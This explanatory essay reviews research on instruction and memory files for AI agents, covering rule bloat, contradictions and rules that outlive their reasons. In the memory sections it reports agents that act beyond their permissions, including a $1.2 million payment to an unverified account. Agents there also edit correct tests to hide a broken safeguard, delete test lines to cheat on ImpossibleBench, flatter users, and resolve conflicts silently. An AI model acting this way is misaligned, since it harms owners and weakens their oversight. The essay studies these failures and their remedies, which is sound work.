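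*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, tested whether instruction files help agents finish their work. The researchers collected 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file. Four coding agents attempted each task with no file, with the developers' file, and with a file the agent had generated itself. They also attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard test built from real software problems, with and without a generated file.

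Generated files reduced the success rate by about 0.5% on SWE-bench and 2% on the new tasks, while developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, though developers' files did significantly better than generated ones. The clearest effect was on cost, which generated files increased by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on the new tasks. Claude Code's average cost per new task rose from $1.15 without a file to $1.30 with the developers' file and $1.33 with a generated one.

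The extra cost arose because the agents mostly followed the files, which led them to run more tests, explore more of the code and reason at greater length. Overviews of the project, which model providers recommend including, didn't help. That result is the closest these experiments come to measuring surplus. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to include only what an agent needs and can't already find in the README, a project's general introduction.

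Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found what looks like the opposite. They ran OpenAI's Codex on 124 small code changes from ten projects, with and without each project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and the median number of output tokens, the units of text a model produces, fell by 16.6%. They suggest that a description of the project may reduce how much the agent has to explore.

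The two studies' results are more alike than their headline findings suggest. In Lulla and colleagues' data, total tokens, which also include everything the agent reads, rose by 1.3% at the median and fell by 9.9% on average, and neither change was significant. So a file can save an agent time without making the task much cheaper. But the studies do differ on Codex. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests, it took slightly more steps and cost more to run with a file, although the cost estimates were imprecise. The choice of projects could explain this, since Lulla and colleagues kept only files that covered the project's conventions, structure and purpose. Lulla and colleagues confirmed in a sample of 50 tasks that the changes weren't trivial, but they didn't otherwise check whether the code worked, so an agent that skipped some necessary tests would have looked efficient.

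A more basic problem is that both studies compare a whole file with no file. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) makes this objection to Lulla and colleagues, who tested the file as a whole and so could not tell which instructions helped. A useful build command might save a minute while three paragraphs of product description waste 30 seconds. To measure bloat, researchers would have to compare a file with the same file after removing the unneeded text.

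### The cost of accumulated regulation

Economists have found the same problem in law. In the most cited estimate, *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations* (2020), Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto calculate that the build-up of federal regulation slowed American economic growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year. They argue that the economy would have been about a quarter larger by 2012 if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level.

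Their measure of regulation, RegData, starts from the same kind of restriction counts as the totals given earlier. Software then estimates how relevant each part of the code is to each industry, which gives every industry a yearly index of restrictions. Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto combined these indices with economic data for 22 industries from 1977 to 2012. They used these data to fit a model in which growth comes from firms investing in better products and new firms entering the market, and in which regulation can distort both decisions. They then reran the model with regulation frozen at its 1980 level and compared the result with actual growth. Small distortions add up in this model because an investment a firm skips this year also leaves less to build on next year.

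The estimate depends heavily on that model. Nobody has observed a modern American economy with the regulations of 1980, so the comparison extrapolates far beyond observed conditions. Troubled industries also tend to attract new rules, as banking did after the 2008 financial crisis, so slow growth could be a cause of regulation rather than a result. And gross domestic product leaves out much of what regulation is for. If a rule on exhaust fumes prevents early deaths, GDP reflects the cost of the filters far more clearly than the extra years of life.

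Goldschlag and Tabarrok used the same RegData counts in *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?* (2018) to test whether industries with more federal regulation, or faster growth in it, had fewer start-ups and less creation and destruction of jobs. They found that regulation explained little or none of the long decline in these measures, which had also happened in lightly regulated industries. This casts doubt on one of the channels through which regulation is supposed to slow growth, but it doesn't refute the growth estimate. Regulation could slow investment in existing firms without deterring new ones, and a comparison between industries would miss a burden that fell on all of them equally.

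The growth estimate has ties to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that promotes market-based policy and has received money from foundations linked to the industrialist Charles Koch. Coffey and McLaughlin worked there, and Mercatus developed RegData and published an early version of the study. These ties are a reason to look closely at the assumptions, but they don't make the result wrong. Tabarrok, who reached the contrary finding, also holds a post at Mercatus.

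RegData's main weakness as evidence about bloat is that, like all rule counts, it can't separate useful rules from surplus ones. Even if the estimate of 0.8 points is right, it measures the cost of all regulation, including the rules a careful editor would keep.

### Whether shorter is better

The main argument for short rule sets used to be that models couldn't handle long ones, but this argument is now much weaker for simple rules on the strongest models. Arize concludes that a file of 2,000 instructions will probably work, but may not be worth the money. Anthropic, which has cut its own system prompt (the standing text that comes before a user's request), still recommends keeping each CLAUDE.md under 200 lines because longer files "reduce adherence". McMillan's experiment, which tested one easy rule in files of up to 500 lines, found no support for that threshold.

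Unnecessary rules still cause problems with better models, however, and in one respect may cause more. A weak model might ignore a badly guessed rule, such as the demand for five uses of "wilderness", but a strong one will probably obey it every time and do all the unnecessary work it calls for. The extra testing and exploration that Gloaguen and colleagues observed came from agents that followed their files well.

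The way instructions are presented still makes a difference on cheaper models, which many people use to run agents. Anand and Chattaraj had a language model rewrite each set of 8 to 20 instructions once, merging those that overlapped and stating which should win in a conflict. The share of instructions followed rose by 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but didn't change reliably for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even after the rewrite, GPT-5-mini followed only about a third of the instructions in the largest sets.

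People also have to read the rules, and their ability to do so hasn't grown as fast as models' ability to follow them. Most of the developers interviewed for *MemoSync* rarely read their files in full, so a model that can follow 2,000 rules may be working under many that its owner has never checked.

Cutting text can also cut requirements, so the shortest file isn't necessarily the best. In one version of CLR-Bench, Qiu and colleagues added instructions to the agent's note-writing step on how to look for the category behind a correction. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites all its notes after each attempt, hardly improved with these instructions. In 69% of cases, its notes no longer mentioned the rule.

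## Contradiction: rules that cannot all be followed

A rule set contains a contradiction if, in some situation, the agent cannot follow all its rules. Even a short file can have one. The purchasing agent's R2 forbids orders from supplier K, while R4 requires the agent to buy printer supplies from K. This is a direct conflict, because the agent can never follow R4 without breaking R2.

R1 and R5 conflict only when a reorder costs more than $500. R1 requires the agent to ask before any purchase above $500, and R5 forbids it to ask about reorders. The agent can follow both when it buys a new $900 desk or reorders $40 of paper. A reorder above $500 might not happen for months, so there is little reason to notice the problem when the agent adds R5 to the file. The agent also made the conflict broader than necessary by turning one remark about paper into a permission covering every reorder.

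Some conflicts appear only among three or more rules, so checking the rules two at a time would miss them. Suppose the file contained R1 and two others, "Replace stock on the day it runs out" and "Do not message the owner at weekends". On a Saturday the toner runs out, and a new supply costs $600. The agent could message the owner and order that day, wait until Monday and ask then, or order without asking. Each option follows two of the rules and breaks the third.

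### How many conflicts to expect

A file of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The six purchasing rules make 15 pairs, the 39 rules in Chakrabarti's median file make 741, and 131 rules, which one file in ten reaches, make 8,515. The number of groups of three grows even faster, from 9,139 with 39 rules to 366,145 with 131.

Most pairs of rules cannot conflict because the rules concern different things. For example, R6 protects the customer list, which has nothing to do with which supplier is cheapest. In the purchasing file, four of the 15 pairs conflict in some situation. Two have already been described. The other two involve R3, which requires the cheapest quote and so conflicts with R2 when K is cheapest and with R4 when K is not.

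A checker can therefore skip most pairs. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) divided Anthropic's 1,490-line system prompt for Claude Code into 56 blocks and labelled each by topic and by whether it required, forbade or advised something. Comparing only blocks whose labels made a clash possible reduced the number of checks from about 15,680 to between 100 and 200.

Mason found 21 problems, including four direct contradictions. The general instructions were to "ALWAYS use" a to-do list tool called TodoWrite, but the instructions for saving and submitting code were never to use it. In 13 other cases, the prompt repeated a constraint in slightly different words. These copies agree for now, but they could conflict if someone edits only one of them. By Mason's count, an ordinary program could have found 20 of the 21 problems by comparing labels, without a language model. But Mason alone labelled the blocks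 and the problems, so it is unclear how many a second reader would confirm or add.

The prompt for Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, had two rules that conflict only in some situations. It required a sentence of explanation before every tool call and limited output to fewer than three lines. The agent can follow both rules if it makes one tool call, but not if it makes ten.

Contradictions also occur in project instruction files, which people and agents maintain together. Dos Santos and colleagues used a language model to check 100 of these files for conflicting instructions. The model flagged 28, and one of the researchers confirmed 16 of those. The file for a project called inkline, for example, gave two different folders for new components. The researchers didn't check the files that the model didn't flag, so the true number could be higher.

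Their figures imply that 13 of the 16 files had at least 200 lines. That is about 31% of the long files in the sample, compared with 5% of the shorter ones. Longer files would be expected to have more conflicts because they contain more pairs of rules that could conflict, but they may also belong to complicated projects that would have more conflicts anyway.

### How law settles conflicts

Lawyers have three traditional maxims for conflicting rules. A higher-ranking rule prevails over a lower-ranking one, a later rule over an earlier one, and a more specific rule over a more general one. The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution writes the first maxim into law by making federal law override state law where the two conflict.

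If a later law always prevailed, it could cancel an earlier one without mentioning it. Lawyers call this implied repeal, and courts are reluctant to find it. They presume that a legislature that wants to repeal a law will say so, and they look first for a reading under which both laws have effect. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the US Supreme Court considered a 1934 law that gave Native Americans preference for jobs at the Bureau of Indian Affairs and a 1972 law that banned racial discrimination in federal employment but did not mention the preference. The Court held that the preference survived, because it covered a narrow case and the two laws could coexist.

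The purchasing file shows why this caution about implied repeal is useful. If R4 had repealed R2, the agent could buy paper and furniture from supplier K again, although nobody had decided that K was reliable for those. Treating R4 as an exception keeps the ban for everything except printer supplies. But R2 then stays in the file with its original wording, which helps rules accumulate and leaves every later reader to work out the exception.

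An agent's rules sometimes conflict. Suppose the owner wrote "Buy office supplies from supplier L" in January, and the agent added "Buy toner from supplier N" in May and "Buy printer supplies from supplier M" in July. When the toner runs out, all three rules apply, and each requires a different supplier.

| Order | Higher rule | Later rule | More specific rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer supplies (R2 and R4) | Equal rank | R4: buy from K | R4: buy from K |
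| A $900 reorder (R1 and R5) | R1: ask | R5: do not ask | Neither |
| Toner (the three invented rules) | Supplier L | Supplier M | Supplier N |

For the $900 reorder, neither rule is more specific, because many large purchases are not reorders and many reorders are not large.

Lawyers resolve such disagreements by ordering the maxims. The maxim about rank normally comes first, and specificity can outweigh recency, as in *Mancari*, where an earlier specific law survived a later general one. On that ordering, the agent should buy its toner from L, or from N if the owner's rule did not exist. But to apply the maxims, the agent needs to know who wrote each rule and when. The purchasing file records dates but not authors, and many instruction files record neither. A project's version history may hold this information, but the agent won't see it unless it checks.

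An owner could also let the strictest rule win. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes designs in which the rules run as a program outside the language model. In one, several sources each return a verdict, and the strictest applies, according to an order declared in advance. Under that principle the agent would ask the owner about the $900 reorder. The owner would have to answer more questions, but would know beforehand how the conflict would be resolved.

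### What it means to delete a rule

An owner who doesn't want to rely on maxims can remove one of the conflicting rules. This is simple when the unwanted requirement is a single line in the file, but harder when it follows from several lines together.

Suppose the file contains R5, "Do not ask for confirmation on reorders", and the agent adds "Treat every order from supplier T as a reorder". Together they imply that the agent must not ask for confirmation on any order from T. It then buys a $450 chair, of a kind the company has never bought before, without asking. The owner wants to remove this ban, but no line in the file states it. Deleting either rule would remove it, so deleting both would give up more than necessary.

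The legal theorist Carlos Alchourrón and the logician David Makinson studied this problem in *Hierarchies of Regulations and Their Logic* (1981). They showed that derogation, the legal term for removing a provision, can be ambiguous because there may be several equally small ways to stop a conclusion from following. They then investigated how ranking the regulations could settle the choice. If the owner cares more about R5, the rule about T should be removed.

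They extended this approach from legal codes to beliefs in general in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985), written with the Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. Philosophers call the result the AGM theory, after the three authors' initials. In this theory, expansion adds a statement, contraction removes one, and revision adds one and gives up whatever contradicts it. A contraction must add nothing new, and the removed statement must no longer follow from what remains unless it is a logical truth.

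AGM gives a general recipe for contraction. If T is a body of statements and c is the conclusion to be removed, then

T ÷ c = ⋂ γ(T ⊥ c)

Here T ⊥ c is the set of the largest subsets of T that do not imply c, γ selects the preferred ones, and ⋂ keeps only what those have in common. For the purchasing file, the largest subsets are the file without R5 and the file without the rule about T. Preferring one subset means deleting one rule, while treating them as equally good means deleting both. AGM applies this formula to theories that already include all their logical consequences, which a written file does not, but the choice is the same. Someone who knows what the rules are for has to choose γ, because logic only identifies the options.

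An agent that only searches its file for the unwanted rule will not find it. It would probably respond to the correction by adding a new rule, such as "Ask before ordering from supplier T". For the chair, any two of the three rules are then compatible but all three together are not, so a check of pairs might miss the contradiction.

### What models do when rules conflict

Few instruction files say which rule takes precedence. Anthropic's documentation warns that if two instructions contradict each other, "Claude may pick one arbitrarily". Experiments show some pattern in these choices, but it varies between models.

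*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested whether models follow the system prompt, which is supposed to have more authority, when it conflicts with the user's message. The researchers put one formatting constraint in the system prompt and an opposing one in the user's message. All eight models followed a constraint at least 94% of the time when it appeared on its own. When the constraints conflicted, the models followed the system prompt 10% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. Three of the eight followed it less often than their behavior with both constraints in the user's message would predict.

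A rule's position can also affect whether a model follows it. In *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models wrote emails, stories and other short texts under contradictory constraints, such as exactly five sentences and at least ten, and were more likely to follow whichever constraint appeared later. This resembles the maxim that the later rule prevails, but a model that sees only the text responds to the order of the lines, which may not match the order in which they were written. Moving sections around to tidy a file could therefore change which rules the model follows.

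The models often recognized the conflicts. When He and colleagues asked whether an instruction contained one, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3% on a measure that penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms. But when the models had to carry out the same kind of instruction, Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned the conflict most often, and did so in only 45% of cases. When the instruction contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o failed to mention them in 97.5% of cases.

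Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, found a similar gap in five small and medium-sized models. They assigned each model two opposing roles with equal authority, such as buyer and seller. When asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models raised the conflict in 96% of responses. In ordinary tasks, half the responses never mentioned it, and 45% followed one role and dropped the other. The roles are broader than most standing rules, so these percentages may not apply to instruction files. However, *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports similar behavior in agents that followed an outdated file over the code that contradicted it, even though they recognized the conflict.

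Prompting models to report conflicts can also produce false alarms. He et al. added a prompt that asked models to check for conflicts and request clarification. GPT-4o then requested clarification on about 96% of the conflicting instructions, up from 1%, but also on about 40% of the instructions that had no conflict. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so on about 84% and 22%, respectively. An owner who received false alarms at those rates would soon stop reading the requests. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at telling the two kinds of instructions apart.

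### Turning a conflict into a condition

Two conflicting rules may each be right in different circumstances. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TTSE*, describe a system that tries to recover the missing conditions. It keeps facts about the environment separately from advice about what to do, and each piece of advice has to take the form "under <condition>: <action>". By default, the agent works through its training tasks in five batches. It has no rules for the first batch and writes its initial set from that experience. After each later batch, the system goes through four steps:

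1. **Blame.** A model reads each failed attempt and decides whether a rule misled the agent. It can blame at most one rule per failure and has to identify the step where the rule did harm.
2. **Retire.** The system removes a blamed rule from use and stores it in a pool with the reason for its removal. In the default settings, one blame is enough.
3. **Contradict and synthesize.** A model searches the pool for rules that give opposite advice about the same thing. If it finds a genuine contradiction, it writes one new rule that states when each piece of advice applies.
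4. **Induce.** A model compares successful and failed attempts and then adds, confirms, edits or removes rules.

In the purchasing example, the system might retire R2 after a failed order because the agent had avoided K during a shortage. It might later retire R4 after a late delivery. The merged rule could be "Order from K during an urgent shortage of printer supplies; otherwise use another supplier".

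Pei and colleagues give a simple argument for stating when each rule applies. Suppose two circumstances are equally likely, each requires a different action, and the agent can't tell them apart. It can then succeed at most half the time. An agent that can identify the circumstances and has a rule for each could succeed every time. This benefit depends on writing the right condition, which the model has to infer from a few failures.

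The default settings also limit which contradictions the system can find, because it searches only among retired rules. R1 and R5 could both stay in use until a large reorder went wrong. The system would then attribute the failure to only one of them, so it would not compare the two until another failure led it to retire the other. Retiring a rule after attributing a single failure to it also risks losing a sound rule when the model has misidentified the cause.

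The complete system performed well in several tests:

| Test | Without learned rules | With TTSE |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks in text (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 69.4% solved | 97.8% solved |
| ScienceWorld, simulated experiments (GLM-5) | 53.1% solved | 73.5% solved |
| GDPevo, business operations (GLM-5) | 0.095 score | 0.262 score |
| PinchBench, office and coding tasks on OpenClaw (GLM-5) | 0.744 score | 0.782 score |

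These results don't show how much the treatment of conflicts contributed, because Pei and colleagues did not run the system without that step. In their comparisons on GDPevo, they removed either the facts or the advice. Advice alone scored 0.238, close to the full system's 0.262. In a test on industrial procedures, a variant that retired rules by their estimated success rate, instead of by blame, raised accuracy from 79.2% to 94.6%. Learning rules from experience clearly helped these agents. Merging contradictory rules plausibly helps too, but nobody has tested it separately.

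### Judgement and predictability

One could object that capable models don't need any of this. A sensible reader of the purchasing file would see that R4 is an exception to R2, and a good model usually will too. In McMillan's experiment, adding a contradictory rule did not detectably change how often Claude Code followed the rule being scored. Mason grants that Claude Code works most of the time despite the contradictions in its prompt, and Anthropic's product remained usable even though the company found conflicting messages in its own transcripts.

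The objection is right about many everyday conflicts, but when a model resolves one by judgement, the owner can't tell from the file what the agent will do. One model might ask about the $900 reorder while its successor places the order, even though nobody has changed the rules. If the agent doesn't mention the conflict, the owner may learn of the difference only from an invoice.

Mason goes further and argues that an agent cannot detect a conflict it resolves, because the judgement that resolves the conflict also hides it. *ConInstruct* and *Silent Arbitration* suggest that this is too strong, since models that did not mention a conflict during a task often recognized it when asked. A separate check by the same model could therefore be useful, and Anthropic's documentation suggests having Claude look for conflicting instructions.

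Judgement can also weaken rules that were meant to be absolute. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six models judge whether 500 conversations broke any of 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models. The judges were almost always more lenient when they saw a rule among the others than when they saw it alone. In one conversation, an AI system told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when given the whole set.

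The verdicts on the whole set disagreed with the rule-by-rule verdicts in roughly 10 to 30% of conversations with two rules and 40 to 80% with all 57. Some of that increase probably comes from errors adding up across the separate checks. If a judge wrongly reported a violation 1% of the time for each rule, and these errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 44% of conversations after 57 checks. The leniency towards individual rules is harder to explain away, although these models were judging conversations, not acting under the rules themselves.

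Stating priorities helped. Liao and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise the rules to make them less ambiguous, and the two best versions both included explicit priorities and exceptions. With the same judge, these versions removed a disagreement between the verdicts in 18% and 21% of all test conversations, and introduced a new one in 4%. The purchasing agent's owner could try something similar by adding a line such as "If your rules conflict with mine, follow mine and tell me", but the file would also have to mark which rules the owner wrote.

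## Loss of original intent: rules that outlast or outgrow their reasons

A rule keeps its original intent as long as it does what its author wanted. The purchasing agent wrote R2, "Do not order from supplier K", after a late delivery in February. If K hires more drivers in April and delivers on time from then on, the reason for R2 no longer applies, but the agent still avoids K.

The file records no reasons, so someone who reviews it in September can't tell that R2 was written because of a late delivery. The reviewer can't rule out a more serious reason, such as K selling counterfeit toner, so keeping R2 seems safer than deleting it, whether or not K has improved.

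R5, "Do not ask for confirmation on reorders", has been too broad since the agent wrote it. The owner made one remark about paper and may still stand by it, but the rule covers every reorder, including one for $900.

The three problems need different repairs. A maintainer can delete a rule whose reason has lapsed. If the reason has been forgotten, the maintainer has to recover it or test the rule before deciding whether to keep the rule. A rule that is too broad needs narrower wording. One rule can have all three problems. If K was late only because of a snowstorm, R2 was too broad from the start, its reason lapsed when the snow melted, and nobody remembered that reason by September.

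### From a small chore to a general permission

The best evidence on overbroad rules comes from *The Memory Trap*, by Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues. The title refers to an agent overgeneralizing from a harmless interaction and then acting unsafely or unreliably on a later task, even though nobody has attacked it or fed it false information.

In the main experiment, each agent first did a formation task, one of 20 small coding chores such as deleting an old TODO file or revoking an unused access token. The first time the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user replied with one of six objections, such as "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note about the user for future sessions.

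The agents did the deployment tasks in a fresh session, with the note loaded automatically. The tasks covered 300 simulated scenarios, half from coding and half from everyday life. In 200 of them, inspecting the situation revealed a reason to ask the user before going ahead. In the other 100, no user was available, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. Acting without asking or checking counted as unsafe. A model judge rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the deployment scenarios at 9. In the system prompt, the researchers had also instructed the agents to be careful with irreversible actions and to check with the user when warranted.

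Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in fewer than 1% of episodes. With notes they had written themselves, they did so in 35 to 81%, depending on the model and the set of scenarios. In one case, a user waived confirmation for deleting some benchmark results, and Sonnet 4.6 wrote "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions (e.g., deletions)". When a user later asked it to apply a month-end payment configuration, it routed about $1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten runs without it.

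Other models were less susceptible. The table averages the coding and everyday results for the 200 scenarios in which the agent should have asked the user. A transcript is the full record of the chore, loaded in place of the note.

| Model | Unsafe without memory | Unsafe with transcript | Unsafe with own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
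| Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

Notes made every model less safe, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the researchers tested separately. But these percentages don't predict how often such accidents happen in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose deployment tasks outside the scope of the original request, and an agent that mostly deletes TODO files would rarely get such a task.

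### Overgeneralizing when writing and when reading

An agent can go wrong when it writes the note or when it later acts on it. Liang and colleagues separate the two with three sets of situations. If H is the original interaction, m is the memory and π is the agent, then:

- sc(H) is the set of situations in which the preference or procedure learned from H is warranted;
- sc(m) is the set of situations that the memory's wording covers;
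- sc_π(m) is the set of situations in which the agent acts on the memory.

In write-time overgeneralization, sc(m) contains a situation outside sc(H), so the memory's wording covers something the interaction didn't justify. In read-time overgeneralization, the agent acts on the memory in a situation outside both sc(H) and sc(m).

In the purchasing example, the owner's remark justified skipping the question for paper, but R5 covers all reorders. An agent that follows R5 literally and reorders a $900 chair without asking is acting on a write-time error. If paper makes up three quarters of all reorders, that agent skips a question it should have asked on the remaining quarter. If the agent had instead written "Do not ask for confirmation on paper reorders" and then stopped asking about toner, the rule would be accurate and the error would be in how the agent read it.

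To measure errors made when notes are written, the researchers had a model compare 599 permission notes with the instructions behind them. The model used a five-level scale that ran from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission, including for irreversible actions that affect other people. It rated 93.0% of the notes as broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average. In a variant where the user said only "you should prioritize speed here", 32 of 575 notes tied the request to the current task.

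The set-up encouraged this to some extent. The researchers told the agents to write notes that would help the user in future sessions, and a note that applied only to one deleted file would not do that. Some people who say "you don't need to keep asking me" do want fewer questions in general, but they are much less likely to want unchecked payments of $1.2 million.

Better wording alone would not have prevented all the harm. A transcript adds no broader wording, so any harm it causes must come from how the agent reads it, and transcripts alone led Sonnet 4.6 to act unsafely in a third of the episodes. When the task was to apply a batch of already reviewed decisions, one of them harmful, transcripts did as much damage as notes for that model, and the researchers can't yet explain why. Notes at the lower levels of the scale still led to unsafe actions in 79% of episodes, compared with 86% for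 the broadest notes. Those rates are too high to be averages over all the models, so they probably describe the most susceptible ones. Even so, an owner who checks an agent's notes for overbroad wording could miss dangerous ones.

### A correct repair in the wrong place

Agents overgeneralize procedures as well as permissions. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues gave agents a small, correct program and an outdated test (code that checks the program's behavior). The agents couldn't edit the program, so the right repair was to update the test. After ten such repairs, one Opus 4.7 note contained the advice "Fix the test to match solution's actual behavior".

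The researchers then reversed the situation in 50 new cases. The test was correct and the program was a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave administrator rights to an unknown role. The agent should have left the test failing and reported the fault. In 82% of episodes with its notes, Sonnet 5 instead changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault. The rate was 3% without memory and under 1% with transcripts of the same ten repairs, so nearly all the damage for this model came from turning the experience into a rule. After a single repair session, the rate was already 54%.

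Most of the tests the agent altered now expected the faulty output. These tests had warned of the fault, but they would now fail if somebody repaired the safeguard, which made the fault harder to fix.

The same kind of notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification. An agent can pass only by violating the specification, and the instructions forbid it to edit the tests. Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of runs without memory and 74% with notes. In one run, Sonnet 5 cited the ten similar cases in its memory, dismissed the ban on editing tests as boilerplate, and deleted the contradictory line. Cheating rose by 19 percentage points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6, so the newer model in each family had the larger increase. But the rate for Fable 5, the most capable of the Claude models tested, rose only from 18% to 19%.

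Requests about tone spread the same way. Notes from users who had asked for kindness after bad news made Sonnet 4.6 prefer the user's weaker poem 55% of the time, up from 21%. After users complained that earlier feedback had been too gentle, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

### Why notes lose their limits

These results seem to conflict with those of Qiu and colleagues, whose agents often wrote rules that were too narrow, such as listing single airlines instead of naming the group, but the right breadth depends on what the user meant. A user who corrects the agent about one airline usually has a larger group in mind, while a user who waives a confirmation may mean it for only one file. An agent that reads a correction too narrowly repeats an error the owner can correct again, but one that reads a permission too broadly may do something irreversible.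 This is a reason to write permissions narrowly even if the agent generalizes freely from corrections.

Some memory systems remove specific details by design. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a prompt that instructs a model to store a rule only if it stays useful after the model removes names, values and wording specific to the source. This favours general lessons, but it would remove the word "paper" from the owner's remark about paper. The format in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) keeps more detail by storing each lesson with its rationale, a short account of the evidence, an observable trigger for when it applies, and a confidence rating.

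Agents also misapply memories in coding tasks based on real project histories. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) examined failures on 76 coding tasks that agents had solved in all three runs without memory, and attributed 115 failures to the addition of memory. Agents tended to follow a remembered solution without reassessing it, and in some cases applied it to the wrong component or extended it beyond what the task needed. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether memory makes agents too eager to please, an outdated preference could affect an answer even when the agent recognized the newer one.

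An agent can keep the full record of its work instead of condensing it into rules, which are quicker to use but easier to misapply. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) compares skills with workflow memory, which gives the agent direct traces of earlier work. Agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of cases with skills and only 0.4% with traces. But the traces were so long that agents ran out of time in 10.6% of cases, compared with 4.4% with skills.

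Liang and colleagues suggest several remedies but tested none of them. Developers could train models to record who gave a permission, for what task and on what occasion, or to treat remembered preferences as evidence when the stakes are high. The software around the model could store each memory with its scope, and ask the user before the agent takes an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. Asking the user seems the most dependable remedy, since it doesn't rely on the model reading its own notes correctly. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), though, memory researchers measure leaks between contexts far more than they enforce scope in advance.

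Two side results hint at how much improving the notes could help. Only 15% of GPT-5.6's permission notes stated a standing rule, versus 69 to 94% for the Claude models, yet its notes still increased unsafe actions. When the memory file already held a long profile of the user's hobbies, Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer standing rules and its unsafe rate fell from 80% to 53%, though the standing rules it did write were as harmful as before.

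### Recording the reason beside the rule

The remedy with the most experimental support is to record a rule's rationale when writing it. In Chakrabarti's growth model, rules pile up because maintainers lose the reasons for them, so keeping the reasons should stop the growth. Yet only 0.9% of the 247,694 rules that Chakrabarti tracked contained a phrase that signals a reason, such as "because" or "so that". Developers rewrote files about a third less often when the files contained at least one recorded reason, but those files may belong to more careful teams.

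To test the idea, Chakrabarti used the IFEval tasks described earlier, in which the agents had to work out hidden instructions from a program's complaints. Those instructions served as the reference set, so one could measure surplus rules directly:

excess size = (number of rules at the end / number of reference rules) − 1

In each round, the program checked two of the hidden requirements. A complaint identified the problem, such as a wrong word count, but not the requirement itself. A new maintainer with no memory of earlier rounds could then add or delete rules but not reword them, which let Chakrabarti track each rule from creation to deletion.

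In the version with comments, every new rule came with a structured note. The note gave a guess about the hidden requirement, with evidence, quoted the failure that prompted the rule, and described what would prove the guess wrong. It also listed guesses that earlier maintainers had ruled out. Later maintainers saw these notes, but the executor didn't. The table gives the results after 51 rounds on 184 sets of tasks.

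| Comments the maintainer could read | Rules at the end | Excess size | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic remarks from a fixed pool | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Recorded reasons for each rule | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

So the agents with recorded reasons did equally well with a third of the rules.

A separate run of 15 rounds helps to explain why. Chakrabarti measured excess against the smallest set of rules that a check had confirmed as sufficient. The excess was 56.0% without comments, 35.9% when maintainers wrote comments that nobody later read, and 12.7% when the comments were also read. Having to state a reason apparently made the maintainers somewhat more careful, but more than half of the benefit came from reading the reasons later.

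In another control, maintainers read comments about unrelated requirements from other tasks. Their rule sets shrank to the minimum size but met about five percentage points fewer requirements than rule sets maintained with the right comments. The maintainers evidently deleted rules they needed because the reasons they read were irrelevant, so a short file is not in itself a sign of good maintenance.

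The form of the comment mattered a great deal. In a smaller test, free-form notes in place of the structured ones lost 99% of the reduction in size. An earlier free-form version ended with even more surplus than no comments at all, because the maintainers recorded what they had tried but not how it had turned out, and their successors carried on with failing ideas. "Explain each rule" is therefore too loose an instruction. The purchasing agent could record something like this:

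| | R2 | R5 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Toner from K arrived nine days late on 6 February | Owner, 6 July: "No need to ask about the paper" |
| Expected effect | No more late deliveries | Fewer questions about paper |
| Grounds for removal | K delivers on time for three months | Owner objects to a paper order |

Anyone reading the R5 column would notice that the rule goes beyond the remark.

Comments give their full benefit only if they stay out of the working agent's context window. When Chakrabarti showed them to the working agent as well, the final rule sets were about 29 percentage points larger relative to the reference, and compliance did not improve.

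### How far the evidence for comments goes

The agents in these experiments met 44.0% of the owner's requirements, compared with about 22% with no rules and 85.6% with the reference set. The comments solved the problem of surplus rules, but the agents still missed many of the right ones. Chakrabarti attributes this to the vague feedback.

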